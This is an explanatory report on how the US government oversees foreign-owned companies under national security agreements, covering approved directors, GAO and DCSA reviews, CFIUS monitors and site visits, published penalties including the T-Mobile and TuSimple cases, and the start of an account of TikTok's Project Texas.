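U.S. Steel has a government-chosen director for a different purpose. Under the terms the companies announced when Nippon Steel completed its purchase in June 2025, the US government holds a "golden share", a single share with special rights, including the right to appoint one independent director. The chief executive and most of the board must be US citizens. The President, or someone he designates, can veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, sending jobs or production abroad, or cutting the investment Nippon Steel promised.

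One director can't win a vote alone, so the government's power at U.S. Steel lies mainly in its vetoes. Using them also takes less inside knowledge than catching a leak at a radar maker, where an engineer could send a design to Sweden and possibly nobody else would know. If U.S. Steel closed a mill, the workers and the town would know at once. The director can warn the government about plans before they become public, but the government doesn't need the director to find out whether the company has kept its main promises.

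### What official reviews found

For its 1996 report, GAO examined 14 foreign-owned contractors. Most of their approved directors thought their job was to make sure the company had security policies and to attend four meetings a year. They didn't check whether staff followed the policies, and they left nearly all supervision of visits to the security officer, who generally knew little about the company's business or its defence programmes.

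This mattered because GAO found hundreds of visits at several companies, some of them long stays and many involving engineers. Staff were supposed to report afterwards what they had discussed. With few exceptions, the reports gave only people's names and the programme's title, so a director who read every one would have learned almost nothing about the technical content.

Directors at a few companies did much more. They interviewed a sample of the technical staff who had met the parent's people, questioned exclusive deals with the parent that might harm the business, and visited more often than once a quarter. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Investigative Service, which then oversaw these contractors, had also concluded in a 1993 survey that directors did best when they set up their own ways to monitor compliance instead of depending mainly on management.

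The Defense Department agreed that some directors needed to be more active but disputed that most had done little. GAO recommended a plan to improve the directors' oversight and independence. The department preferred to educate and encourage them, even though both it and GAO had seen directors reject encouragement.

The Defense Security Service returned to the problem 22 years later in a 2018 white paper, after more than a year of research and discussions with officials and companies. The agency praised most directors' careers and commitment but wanted a wider range of skills. It argued that a board of only security experts might enforce the agreement strictly while the business failed, and that one of only business executives might make money but lose secrets. It planned to judge each nominee by what they would add to the board, including knowledge of the company's industry and technology.

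The Defense Security Service also expected directors to have enough time for the work. It would normally reject anyone who sat on more than three other boards, and wanted to hear about any new role that took over 250 hours a year. It expected directors to attend every board and committee meeting, visit sites, talk to the security officer and take part in the agency's inspections. Each would have to explain how they had dealt with threats to the company. Boards would evaluate their own members, and the agency could withdraw its approval of a director who wasn't doing the job.

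These were plans, and the paper hedged many of them with phrases such as "will likely be required". Some were less novel than they looked, because many companies already considered a nominee's wider experience, according to Crowell & Moring's *DSS Initiative to Adopt a More Holistic Evaluation of FOCI Boards* (2018). The law firm welcomed a hint that the agency might relax its ban on nominees' earlier ties to the company.

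Of the paper's proposals, the one on training was most clearly acted on. The paper proposed that new directors complete basic courses within 45 days of approval. By 2020 DCSA offered them a six-module course, and GAO reported in 2026 that DCSA provides an online curriculum on foreign-ownership agreements and the work of the security committee.

A 2005 GAO audit looked at how well the government supervises the boards. GAO studied 27 contractors' files, visited nine field offices and spoke to security officials, managers and board members at eight of the contractors. Two government officials admitted that they hadn't held the required annual meeting, one with a contractor under a proxy agreement and the other with one under a security control agreement. The sample wasn't representative, so it can't establish how common such lapses were. The supervising agency kept compliance reports in paper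 files at its field offices and didn't compare them to see how contractors were doing overall.

GAO also found that one contractor had hired a foreign citizen as its president without telling the agency, which learned of it nine months later from the company's website. At another, a foreign citizen had sat on the board for 15 months before GAO's auditors noticed. The Defense Department rejected seven of GAO's eight recommendations and partly accepted the other.

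The department later changed course, and by the time GAO published *Protecting Classified Information* (2018), it had carried out 13 of 16 recommendations from GAO's earlier work on contractor security and improved how it identified firms with possible foreign influence. But it was unable to review about 60 percent of cleared facilities in fiscal year 2016.

DCSA completed 4,634 security reviews in fiscal year 2025, and it treats foreign-influenced facilities as a priority. Its 2024 guidance lists any such facility that goes more than 18 months without a review as a key risk. In 2005, the rule for firms under the stronger agreements was a review every 12 months. Officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for each year that a review is late.

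One weakness from 2005 remains. A computer system has replaced the paper files, but DCSA staff told GAO that it can't identify trends over time. Headquarters doesn't publish an annual report on those trends either. DCSA is building a new system, which it expects to finish in fiscal year 2028. Until then, officials may find it hard to tell whether boards in general are doing well, even if they know how a particular board is doing.

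Inside Defense reported that the inspector general recommended a central repository of classified defence contracts and clearer guidance on national interest determinations. Both concern coordination inside the government, and neither would help officials much in judging how well a director was performing.

There is no good evidence on how many secrets these boards have protected or lost. In 1990, Defense Department officials told GAO that they knew of no compromised information under special security agreements, though most of the current and former officials GAO consulted thought the policy was inadequate for the number of agreements. GAO's 1996 review did not try to determine whether foreign owners had obtained anything they shouldn't have. Verstein interviewed directors, officials and lawyers for research he called a peek inside "a very black box". He judged the security results mixed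 and thought the boards' high cost often made them a poor choice.

### Whether directors learn only what management tells them

The main criticism of approved directors is that they can forbid almost anything but learn mostly what management chooses to tell them. The 1996 findings support this criticism, and so does the design of the job. A part-time director sees the company at a few meetings a year, and the person who watches it every day is one of its employees. DCSA has much the same problem, since contractors report most of the security violations it records.

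The best reply is that directors can make management tell them more. Proxy holders can remove the other directors and decide who runs the company, so a chief executive who misled them would risk being fired. The company can't dismiss its security officer without the consent of the committee's chair, which gives the officer some protection when delivering bad news. Directors can also question engineers themselves, as the more active ones did in the 1990s.

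Directors also make many decisions in advance. If the Swedish group wants to run the radar maker's payroll, the company has to get permission first. Running it without permission would itself be a breach, so nobody would have to judge motives, as at David Newman's guarded gate.

This reply is strong for contacts that people ask permission for, but much weaker for those they hide. An engineer who wants to pass a design to the parent won't fill in a visit request, and people in an approved meeting can discuss a forbidden subject. To catch either, directors need information beyond what the people involved volunteer, such as network traffic records or separate interviews with those who attended.

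The reply is also weaker for special security agreements, because the outside directors have less control over management and more of the owner's influence to monitor.

So the criticism applies more to the way many directors have worked than to their powers, especially their powers under a proxy agreement. The 1993 survey suggests that the more inquisitive directors did better, although it relied on officials' judgement of who had succeeded. The job doesn't require directors to be that inquisitive, and the 2018 white paper was still calling for much of what GAO had praised in a few directors in 1996.

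The directors' technical knowledge is a harder limit. A retired general can probably judge whether a visit to a radar laboratory is justified, but may not be able to tell whether a network diagram matches the actual network. The proxy template requires the directors to appoint an independent auditor to examine the company's accounts every year, but has no similar requirement for its computer systems. DCSA specialists check the systems that hold classified information, but the company's everyday email to its parent probably travels over other networks, where the directors mostly depend on the company's own staff to notice a leak.

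## Appointing monitors and auditors, and inspecting on site

Directors who can't tell whether a network diagram matches the network need help from someone who can. Some CFIUS agreements require the company to hire an outside monitor or auditor whom the government approves. Many also let officials inspect on site. GAO's *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024), an audit of how five agencies monitor these agreements, examined 19 of them. Eight required the company to hire at least one outside firm, and 16 gave officials the right to enter and inspect. The 19 weren't a representative sample, so the proportions across all agreements could differ.

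### How a monitor gets the job

Suppose a Japanese group buys a genetic-testing company in Ohio and promises that only approved employees in the United States will be able to open customers' records. If the agreement requires a monitor, the appointment would go roughly like this:

1. The company finds a candidate, often a consulting firm with a team of specialists, and nominates it.
2. The monitoring agencies look at the candidate's qualifications and approve or reject it.
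3. The company signs a contract with the monitor and pays its fees. The government pays nothing.
4. The monitor plans what it will check and how often, and the agencies can comment on the plan.

The Treasury's guidance for its staff on selecting monitors is internal, and the agreements themselves may not say much about what a monitor should be able to do. In *Third Party Monitors in CFIUS National Security Mitigation Agreements*, Cook, Levesque and Shahid (2021) argued that agreements should spell out the monitor's tasks and required qualifications. They pointed to the Justice Department's policy for monitors in criminal settlements, which requires the settlement to contain both. All three worked at Ankura, a consulting firm that sells monitoring, so they had an interest in terms that favour specialists. But they had a point, because if the Ohio company's agreement asked only for "a monitor",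 the company could nominate lawyers to read its security policies when the government needed engineers to examine its database.

To prevent one kind of conflict of interest, Congress requires CFIUS, under section 721 in the U.S. Code, to ensure that an independent monitor owes no fiduciary duty to the parties, meaning no legal duty to put their interests first. Lawyers owe their clients this duty, so the Ohio company's own law firm shouldn't be the monitor.

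This rule doesn't change the commercial relationship. The monitor still bills the company it is watching, and it may hope that the company's executives and lawyers will recommend it to others. But the same few agencies approve the monitors for every agreement, so a monitor that covered up a breach would risk losing future work if the agencies found out.

A company can also have its own reasons to want a credible monitor. The space company Momentus entered a national security agreement in June 2021, reproduced in Law Insider's *National Security Agreement* (2021). It bound Momentus and its investors, including two Russian nationals, and named the Defense Department and the Treasury as monitoring agencies. When the agreement ended in early 2024, Momentus announced that outside monitoring had continued throughout, partly to "develop a record of performance". A good record from a monitor the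 agencies trusted would presumably have helped Momentus argue that the agreement was no longer needed.

### How monitoring differs from an audit

An auditor looks back over a set period and determines whether the company kept its promises. A monitor continuously works with the company and reports to the agencies. GAO gives an example of each. One agreement required an initial audit and let the agencies demand another every year. Another made a company replace certain software, and required a monitor to review the replacement on site and report on it periodically.

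The difference matters most for how quickly somebody notices a problem. Suppose that in April a manager at the Ohio company gives an engineer in Osaka an account on the customer database. A monitor who checks the accounts against the list of approved employees every month could spot it in May. An auditor who comes every March couldn't spot it for almost a year, and might then miss it by checking only a sample of accounts.

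Cook and colleagues describe how monitors organise this work. After a first meeting with the company's leaders, the monitor turns each promise in the agreement into a set of controls, which are safeguards meant to ensure the company keeps that promise. The controls might be written policies, staff training, business processes or computer systems. The monitor then decides how often to review each control, from weekly to yearly, or only once. The monitor arranges each review with the company's security officer, obtains the evidence and records whether the control seems to work.

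So "continuous" monitoring consists mostly of small, scheduled checks. The security officer, who works for the company, knows what the monitor is about to review and may well supply the evidence. If the officer emails over a spreadsheet of database accounts, the monitor is inspecting the company's records, which is level two on the four-level scale of access. To reach level three, the monitor would have to retrieve the list directly from the database.

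Monitors can go further than this. Ankura's list of technical work includes reviewing source code, which is level three, and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a building or network. Penetration testing is level four because the result depends on how the locks and firewalls hold up under attack, rather than on what the company has written about them. Monitors may also use software to search employees' messages for forbidden transfers of data. It is unknown how many monitors do any of this, because CFIUS doesn't publish their plans or reports.

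Monitors also give the company a lot of advice. Cook and colleagues describe them coaching the security officer, supplying templates for security policies and helping build separate, secure systems for sensitive data. They may even argue the company's side to the agencies when it wants to change how it meets its obligations. In an earlier Ankura article, *Successful CFIUS Monitorships*, Cook, Banerji and Klemencic (2018) called the monitor an "honest broker" who needs the trust of both the government and the business.

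This advice probably prevents some breaches, especially at companies that have never run a security programme. Treasury officials told GAO that violations typically happen early on, while companies are still writing their policies and working them into the business. But a monitor that designed the Ohio company's access rules will later be checking its own work, and would have to admit its own mistake to report that the rules are badly designed. An auditor that had no part in setting up the rules wouldn't have this problem. It may be best to have both, although the company would then pay two firms.

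### What officials can see on a site visit

The agencies also send their own officials to inspect companies. According to GAO, the officials first coordinate with the company and draw up an agenda. During the visit they may tour the premises, review records and systems, and follow up on earlier problems. They meet the company's managers and, where the agreement provides for them, its security officer and security director. They also interview some employees who aren't managers. The monitor or auditor may join the visit.

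Officials often bring specialists from elsewhere in their departments on site visits, such as Navy engineers, Army chemists or Energy Department physicists. The Defense Department brought several technical experts to one visit involving the semiconductor industry. After a visit, the officials write up their findings and can require changes. They told one company, for example, to update a policy and its staff training.

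CFIUS lists similar activities for its 2025 visits, including checks of "logical" access (access to computer systems). The table shows what each activity might involve at the Ohio company and where it falls on the four-level scale.

| Activity | What it might involve | Level of access |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with senior executives | The chief executive explains who can open customers' records | 1 |
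| Interviews with other staff | A database engineer describes who actually asks for records | 1, but the answers can contradict management's |
| Inspection of records | Officials read access logs, visitor lists and training records | 2 |
| Inspection of systems | Officials look at the permission settings in the database | 3 |
| Checks of physical access | Officials read the list of active badges, or try a cancelled badge at the door | 2 for the list, 4 for the door |
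| Checks of computer access | Officials examine the live list of accounts, or try to open a record from an account that should be blocked | 3 for the list, 4 for the attempt |

CFIUS says that officials "verify" access but doesn't explain how, so a visit could include a real test at level four or only a review of paperwork. Some visits are virtual, and an official on a video call can't personally test whether a door is locked.

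Because the company helps to arrange the visit, it has time to prepare. It could delete the Osaka engineer's account the day before, but it would be harder to remove every trace of that account from a year of logs or to make sure that no employee mentions it. CFIUS also expects security officers and directors to be available to meet officials without anyone else from the company present, which should make it easier for the officers and directors to raise something awkward.

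### How often officials visit

CFIUS agencies made 43 site visits in 2023 and 79 in 2024, according to the law firm Fenwick's *CFIUS Annual Report Shows Oversight and Monitoring Remain Active* (2025). They made 40 in 2025.

At the end of 2024 the committee was monitoring 242 agreements and conditions, so the 79 visits that year work out to about one per agreement every three years. In 2025 there were 40 visits for 234 agreements and conditions, or about one every six years. By contrast, Treasury officials told GAO that visits should generally happen at least once a year, and the Defense Department's target was one or two a year for each case.

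But these averages probably don't describe many companies. Officials choose whom to visit according to the type of risk, the complexity of the agreement and the company's record, so a complicated or troubled case may get several visits in a year and a simple one may get none. Agreements that protect the government's supply of a product tend to be simple, and they made up almost half of the Defense Department's cases at the end of 2022. An official checking one may only have to confirm that the company still makes the product.

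The total of 234 also includes conditions on deals that the parties abandoned, most of which need less monitoring. If half of the 234 needed no visit, the 40 visits would cover each of the others about once every three years. If officials visited ten difficult companies twice each, the 40 visits would have reached only 30 companies. CFIUS doesn't publish how many different companies it visited, how many of the visits were virtual or how long they lasted. The count also excludes the work of outside monitors, who may be at a company every week.

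MLex and Covington explain the fall in 2025 differently. MLex attributes it to the Trump administration scaling back the Biden administration's push for compliance. It calculates a five-year average of 47 visits, or 39 without 2024, and concludes that inspections have returned to their usual range. Covington thinks the more likely causes are staff cuts and turnover, new duties under other national security programmes, and pauses in spending and travel early in the administration. It doesn't think the agencies now care less about compliance.

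Both could be right, since an administration that wanted more visits could have protected the staff and travel money for them. A return to the usual range isn't very reassuring, because visits were near that range when GAO did its research in 2022 and 2023, and officials already said they couldn't make as many as they should.

### The staff behind the visits

GAO found that the agencies had added staff since 2016, but that active agreements had roughly quadrupled in the decade to 2022, to almost 230. Officials at three of the five agencies said they didn't have enough people. The Defense Department wanted each case officer to handle no more than 15 agreements, but each had about 27. The Energy Department sometimes declined to lead on agreements in its own field because it lacked staff. It left them to an agency with more people, so the agency that best understood a technology might not be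 the one responsible for checking it.

A shortage of government staff can weaken oversight before monitoring starts. The first phase of an agreement takes the most work, because the company is nominating people, hiring outside firms and writing policies, all of which need official approval. Defense Department officials told GAO that agreements often give the agencies a fixed period to respond. Agencies that miss the deadline may lose the chance to object. An overworked case officer could therefore let through a weak monitor, whose reports the government would then rely on for years.

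GAO made five recommendations to the Treasury, which accepted them all. By mid-2025 the Treasury had carried out three, according to GAO's progress notes. It had put in writing the purpose of its larger monitoring team and a target caseload for each person. CFIUS had agreed on procedures for amending and ending agreements, including a review of each agreement every two years. The agencies had also started to meet twice a year to discuss staffing.

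Two recommendations remained open. The Treasury had drafted procedures for deciding how to respond to violations, but the other agencies had not yet agreed to them. It also hadn't finished analysing whether it had enough monitoring staff. CFIUS has committed to reviewing every two years whether each agreement is still necessary, but at the 2025 rate of site visits, the average agreement would get one only every six years.

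MLex reports that the Treasury's CFIUS programme grew from the equivalent of 88 full-time employees in fiscal year 2023 to 122 in 2024, and that the Biden administration asked for 138 in 2025. Those figures include staff who review new deals, so they don't show how many people monitored old ones.

More recent accounts describe thinner staffing across the government. Covington reported in August 2026 that, besides the turnover, experienced officials were dividing their time among several newer programmes. CFIUS acknowledged "considerable staffing shortages" in its report on 2025, when gaps in government funding disrupted its work. It added that the Treasury was still hiring and wanted more staff for all its functions, including compliance. Neither account gives the current number of people who monitor agreements.

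The FBI helps the agencies vet people, suppliers and policies, but it has no agents or analysts devoted to monitoring these agreements, according to Kevin Vorndran's July 2024 declaration in the U.S. Supreme Court papers. If the Osaka engineer were passing records to a foreign intelligence service, the FBI might discover it through its ordinary work, but nobody there would routinely check whether the Ohio company was following its agreement.

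### Whether outside monitors are a good substitute

The case for outside monitors is largely practical. The agencies would struggle to keep a penetration tester, a database specialist and a source-code reviewer on staff for every kind of company they oversee. CFIUS says outside firms often have technical or industry expertise and can deploy people quickly. Their staff can also be on site far more often than an official with 27 cases can. The company pays for the monitor, so the cost falls on the people who want the deal. Cook and colleagues add that using monitors lets the agencies save their own staff for enforcement and the riskiest cases.

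One objection to this arrangement is that the company chooses the monitor, pays it and provides its access. A monitor can't examine a server it doesn't know about, and one that argues with the company over every document may find the work slow and unpleasant. An open refusal is less of a problem, because the monitor can report it and the agencies can draw their own conclusions. Cook and colleagues say that a good monitor will investigate a suspected breach itself if the company declines to. It is hard to know whether most monitors would do this, because the main public descriptions of their work come from people who sell monitoring services.

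A harder problem is that the government may not be able to tell good monitoring from bad. Suppose the monitor in Ohio reports every quarter that the access controls are working. The agencies would get the same report if the monitor had looked only at the security officer's spreadsheets. To tell the difference, an official would need to know how the monitor reached its conclusion and have the skill to judge the method. The Treasury has internal guidance for reviewing audit reports, and the Defense Department told GAO that it had hired a cybersecurity expert to review companies' data security policies. These steps help, but one expert can't check much of the monitors' technical work.

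Officials could check a monitor by repeating some of its work. On a site visit, a government engineer could pick three of the monitor's monthly reviews at random, pull the list of database accounts for those months and see whether the monitor had missed anything. This would take only hours, and the monitor would have good reason to be careful if officials visited often enough for it to take the possibility of a check seriously. This method would work for bright-line rules, such as a list of who may open a database, but not for rules that depend on why somebody wanted the data, which was David Newman's worry about TikTok.

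So monitors can add to the government's own inspections, but they are a poor replacement for them. The Treasury seems to have had doubts too, since its officials told GAO that they expected their larger staff to reduce CFIUS's reliance on outside monitors. Defense Department officials responded that the whole committee should make that choice. The number of visits rose in 2024 but fell back to about its 2023 level by 2025, which suggests that the agencies still rely on monitors at the companies that have them. Eleven of the 19 agreements GAO examined didn't require an outside firm. Between visits to companies like those, the agencies learn mainly from the company's own reports and its security officer.

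## How breaches came to light and what followed

When a monitoring agency concludes that a firm has broken its agreement, it can recommend that CFIUS fine the firm. The published fines are the best public evidence of which breaches the government has caught, though they show much less about how it caught them. The U.S. Treasury's *CFIUS Enforcement* web page lists nine penalties from 2018 to 2024, eight for breaking mitigation terms and one for false statements and forged documents in a filing.

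### The published penalties

| Year | Penalty | Breach | Who or what brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1 million | Repeated breaches, including a failure to set up security policies and send CFIUS adequate reports | Unknown, but the agencies could see the poor reports for themselves |
| 2019 | $750,000 | Failure to restrict and properly monitor access to protected data, as a temporary order required | Unknown |
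| 2023 | $100,000 | Missed deadline for selling the foreign owner's stake | Unknown; the firm gave no timely warning |
| 2023 | $200,000 | Missed deadline for selling the foreign owner's stake, after repeated breaches of other terms | Unknown; the firm gave no timely notice |
| 2023 | $990,000 | Failure, twice, to keep a statement about foreign ownership on the firm's website | Unknown; the firm did not disclose it |
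| 2024 | $8.5 million | Majority shareholders removed all the independent directors, leaving the security director's seat vacant | Unknown from the Treasury's account |
| 2024 | $60 million | T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and reported some incidents late | Unknown |
| 2024 | $18 million | Failure to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary when the deal closed | Unknown |

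The Treasury doesn't identify who discovered any of the eight breaches, though security directors, monitors, auditors or journalists may well have found some. CFIUS is more open about how it finds deals that companies should perhaps have filed but didn't. Its annual report for 2025 lists sources including tips from the public, media reports, classified reporting and referrals from other agencies. A similar list for breaches would help show whether directors and monitors are finding them.

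In five of the eight cases, the breach was easy to see from outside the firm or in an agency's own files: a missing web statement, two missed deadlines, poor reports and an empty board seat. Only three cases concerned what had happened to data or assets inside the company. Overseers may be missing most hidden breaches, or such breaches may be rare or too hard to prove.

The list may also be incomplete. CFIUS's annual report for 2024 counted five penalties, according to the National Law Review, but the Treasury's page and the copy on CFIUS's new website list only four for that year. Even so, fines have become much more common. CFIUS issued two between 1975 and 2022. In August 2024, US officials said it had issued six in the previous 18 months, Insurance Journal (2024) reported.

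### T-Mobile's late reports

T-Mobile US, a phone company whose ultimate owner is German, signed a national security agreement in 2018 in connection with its merger with its rival Sprint. CFIUS determined that T-Mobile broke the agreement between August 2020 and June 2021 by failing to take appropriate measures against unauthorised access to certain sensitive data and failing to report some of the incidents promptly. CFIUS concluded that the violations harmed national security.

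The committee sent T-Mobile a first notice of penalty in 2023 and settled the case in 2024 for $60 million, the largest fine in the committee's history. It also broke with its usual secrecy by naming T-Mobile publicly, according to BNN Bloomberg's *US Watchdog Cfius Discloses $60 Million Fine Against T-Mobile* (2024). T-Mobile said technical problems had affected a few law enforcement requests for information.

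CFIUS hasn't disclosed what the data was, who saw it or how many incidents there were. *CFIUS—Locked and Loaded* (2024), by the law firm Weil, notes that the committee gave no aggravating or mitigating factors either, so outsiders can't tell why it set the penalty at $60 million. It is also unclear whether T-Mobile eventually reported the incidents it hadn't reported on time or somebody else found them.

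The late reports mattered because CFIUS relied on the company to tell it when something went wrong, which is the first of the four levels of access. If a company reports an intrusion the next day, officials can ask for the access logs and question the people involved, but a year later the logs may be gone and the data may have spread widely. US officials said that T-Mobile's delay held up their efforts to investigate and limit any harm, but gave no details.

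### The firm that lost its independent directors

The Treasury doesn't name the firm it fined $8.5 million, but its account closely matches events at TuSimple, a self-driving truck company in San Diego that settled with CFIUS in 2024 without admitting fault. FreightWaves' *TuSimple plans to settle federal fraud lawsuit for $189M* reports that the settlement concerned 2022 vacancies in the security director's position and on the government security committee, as well as questions about whether TuSimple had transferred intellectual property in violation of its agreement.

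TuSimple accepted a national security agreement in February 2022, when CFIUS finished reviewing the company's relationship with its Chinese investors. Under it, the company adopted a technology control plan, appointed a security officer, set up a government security committee on its board and reported periodically to the monitoring agencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California self-driving truck firm TuSimple fires CEO over dealings with China* (2022).

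Later that year the board investigated the company's dealings with Hydron, a startup working on self-driving trucks mostly in China. Mo Chen, one of TuSimple's two founders, was a leading figure in Hydron. The investigation found that TuSimple employees had spent paid hours working for Hydron in 2021. It also found that people had shared confidential information with Hydron without telling the government security committee, according to *TuSimple names new CEO, replaces ex-boss fired after probe*.

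On 30 October the board fired the chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, the other founder. TuSimple said it then contacted CFIUS on its own initiative. But the Wall Street Journal reported on the day of the firing that CFIUS was already investigating, so the directors may not have been the first to alert the government.

In November the founders, Hou and Chen, responded by removing all four independent directors. FreightWaves' *Cheng Lu returns as CEO at TuSimple; independent directors dumped* reports that they held special shares with ten votes each and together had enough votes to do this. One of the four, Reed Werner, had headed the government security committee, according to Air Freight News' *Self-driving startup TuSimple ousts CEO, independent directors*. Hou, the only director left, then gave board seats to Chen and to a returning chief executive. The company told the securities regulator that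 it had not yet assigned anybody to the security committee.

TuSimple later appointed a new security director, Michael Mosier, who had worked on national security at the Treasury and the Justice Department. CFIUS settled its case about a year and a half after the removals.

The directors did part of their job by uncovering dealings that nobody had brought to the security committee. But shareholders could dismiss them, and did so within two weeks of their firing Hou. The vacancy was easy to discover because TuSimple was publicly listed and had to disclose board changes. At a private company, CFIUS might have had to wait for the firm or one of the dismissed directors to tell it.

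The press later uncovered something potentially more serious. Bellan (2025), in *TuSimple sent sensitive self-driving data to China*, summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that TuSimple had sent a Chinese truck maker, Foton, what amounted to the blueprint of its self-driving system. The transfers took place around February 2022, about a week after TuSimple had promised the US government to stop them. CFIUS reportedly concluded that they did not technically break the agreement. Senator Josh Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to AG Bondi on Export Violations*, nevertheless called them a "blatant disregard" of it and asked the Justice Department to investigate. (Bellan puts the fine at $6 million, against the Treasury's $8.5 million.)

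If CFIUS was right, the problem lay in the terms of the agreement, because a monitor could have seen every file sent to China and still had no breach to report.

### How CFIUS sets penalties

CFIUS published its first penalty guidelines in 2022. They contain no fixed scale of fines. Officials weigh the harm to national security, whether the firm acted deliberately, how long the breach lasted, the seniority of the people who knew about it, and how well the firm responded. They also consider whether the firm's security officer had enough authority, access and independence.

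A firm that reports its own breach can expect some credit, depending on how promptly and fully it reports. Officials count the delay from when the firm knew of the breach or had reason to know, so a firm can't improve its position by refusing to look for breaches. But the credit isn't guaranteed, and CFIUS can still fine a firm that reports a breach and fixes everything.

Instead of imposing a fine, an agency may send a "determination of noncompliance" letter. The letter records the breach, and CFIUS can hold it against the firm if there is another. Agencies generally use these letters for first-time, accidental and limited breaches that did no harm, but some of the Treasury's examples sound serious. One firm didn't keep protected information on a separate network, and another transferred assets to a foreign-controlled company in violation of an order. The Treasury doesn't publish how many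 letters the agencies send, so the list of fines leaves out an unknown number of breaches that the government caught.

CFIUS can respond to a breach with fines, seek court orders, reopen the deal, negotiate a plan to fix the breach, or require the firm to file its future deals with it for up to five years. These remedies take time.

A rule that took effect on 26 December 2024 raised the maximum fines, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Penalties and Stronger Enforcement Authorities on Foreign Investment in U.S.* The old limit for breaking an agreement was $250,000 per violation or the value of the deal, whichever was greater. The new rule raises the fixed sum to $5 million, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*, and keeps alternatives based on value. The change probably makes little difference to companies like T-Mobile, whose merger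 was worth billions.

The change matters more for false statements. The party that CFIUS fined in 2024 over the forged documents paid $1.25 million, the maximum for five misstatements. Under the new limit, the maximum would be $25 million.

Higher fines may discourage breaches, but they don't necessarily encourage firms to report them. Suppose a firm would be fined $10 million if CFIUS discovered a breach first, or $4 million if the firm reported it. Judging only by the money, the firm should report the breach if it thinks CFIUS has more than a 40 percent chance of finding out. Making both fines five times larger doesn't change that threshold. To make reporting more attractive, CFIUS would have to offer a bigger discount or catch more of the firms that stay silent. The 2024 rule may help it catch more of them, because it also widened the committee's power to demand information, including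 from people who weren't parties to the deal.

### Why there was no announced fine for 2025

CFIUS announced no monetary penalty for 2025 and didn't say why. Its annual report records two formal findings that companies had failed to make a mandatory filing, but no fine for breaking an agreement. Pillsbury cautions that the committee may have imposed penalties without disclosing them.

Firms may have been complying better, since T-Mobile's fine gave them a reason to be careful and CFIUS says it has projects to teach companies good practice. But agencies still found breaches on some of their 2025 site visits, according to A&O Shearman's reading of the annual report. CFIUS doesn't publish how many, so outsiders can't compare 2025 with earlier years.

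Another possibility is that CFIUS became more cooperative. The annual report describes agencies working with firms to correct problems and says that "many instances of noncompliance do not result in a penalty." A more cooperative approach would fit the administration's wish to reduce the burden on investors, but the noncompliance letters show that CFIUS also let some firms off without a fine in earlier years.

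The government hasn't become more lenient in every area. In February 2026 the Justice Department sued the Chinese company Suirui for failing to sell an American business, Jupiter Systems, as the President had ordered. This was the first lawsuit of its kind, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order*. In October 2026 the Treasury issued its first fine under a separate programme that covers American investments abroad. *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026) reports that Amidi had failed to notify the Treasury of an investment of only $92,478. Neither case involved a mitigation agreement, so they are limited evidence of how CFIUS treats firms that break one.

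The agencies may also have detected fewer breaches in 2025. They made about half as many site visits as in 2024, and a government shutdown disrupted CFIUS's work for about a month and a half, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026). However, CFIUS's cases take years. T-Mobile's violations, for example, ended in June 2021, three years before the public heard about the fine. If the agencies missed more breaches in 2025, the effect on fines might not appear until 2027 or 2028.

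The more cooperative approach has the most direct support, because CFIUS itself says it leaves many breaches unpunished. But one year without a fine is weak evidence that anything changed, since the Treasury's list also has no fines for 2020, 2021 or 2022.

### The breaches nobody saw

The number of fines depends on how many breaches firms commit, what share of them the government discovers and what share of those it fines. If firms commit 20 breaches, and the government discovers 80 percent of them and fines half of those, it issues eight fines. It also issues eight if firms commit 400 breaches and it discovers 10 percent and fines a fifth of those. The Treasury's list of eight fines is consistent with both cases, so we can't tell from the list which is closer to the truth.

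Surprise audits would provide better evidence. Officials could pick agreements at random, arrive without warning and look for the same kinds of breach at each firm. If they found breaches at three of 30 firms, they could estimate that about a tenth of all firms had one. If they found none, the true share could still be as high as about 10 percent, because 30 is a small sample. They would miss any breach their methods couldn't detect, such as a permitted data transfer that somebody requested for a forbidden reason.

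Planting violations would measure detection directly, because the officials would know how many breaches there were to find. At the Ohio genetic-testing company, for example, they could secretly arrange for an engineer in Osaka to have a forbidden account that opened only fake customer records, then see whether the monitor or the security officer reported it. If they planted 20 such accounts across several firms and overseers reported 14, the detection rate would be 70 percent, though with so few tests the true rate could be from about 50 to 85 percent. Real offenders may hide their tracks better than the officials do, so the tests would probably overstate how often real breaches are detected.

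A third method is to have two teams search separately and compare their findings. Suppose a monitor finds 20 breaches and a government team finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The government team found half of the monitor's breaches, so it probably found about half of all breaches, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams found 25, so both missed about five. This works only if the teams search independently. If both relied on the same spreadsheet from the security officer, they would tend to miss the same breaches, and the estimate would be too low.

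CFIUS's report on 2025 doesn't list surprise audits or planted violations among its monitoring tools. Agencies may use them without saying so, and some agreements may give officials inspection rights broad enough for unannounced visits. But CFIUS has published no results from such tests, and without such results even its own officials would struggle to estimate how many breaches they miss.

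## What was seen inside TikTok from 2022 to 2026

CFIUS never signed the agreement ByteDance proposed for TikTok in August 2022, so it had no terms to enforce. TikTok carried out much of the proposal anyway, under the name Project Texas. It hired the staff, moved the data and let Oracle, an American cloud computing company, start reading its code. But the government never took up the role the proposal gave it, which included approving directors and receiving reports from Oracle and other outside overseers.

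### What TikTok put in place

TikTok began the project in March 2021, according to its 2023 handout *Protecting U.S. National Security Interests*. By July 2022 it was sending all new American traffic to Oracle's cloud, and in August Oracle began reviewing the app's source code. In October, TikTok limited access to its part of Oracle's cloud to people in its data subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security (TikTok USDS). In January 2023, TikTok opened a "transparency center" in Maryland, where inspectors could read the code.

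Adam Presser, then TikTok's head of operations, gave a later account in a June 2024 declaration included in the U.S. Supreme Court papers. By then TikTok had spent more than $2 billion on the project, and TikTok USDS had over 2,000 employees in offices separate from the rest of the company. Every American user was on a version of TikTok that ran in Oracle's cloud. Oracle could read all the source code, including the code for the recommendation engine that chooses each person's videos, at sites in Maryland, Colorado, Britain and Australia.

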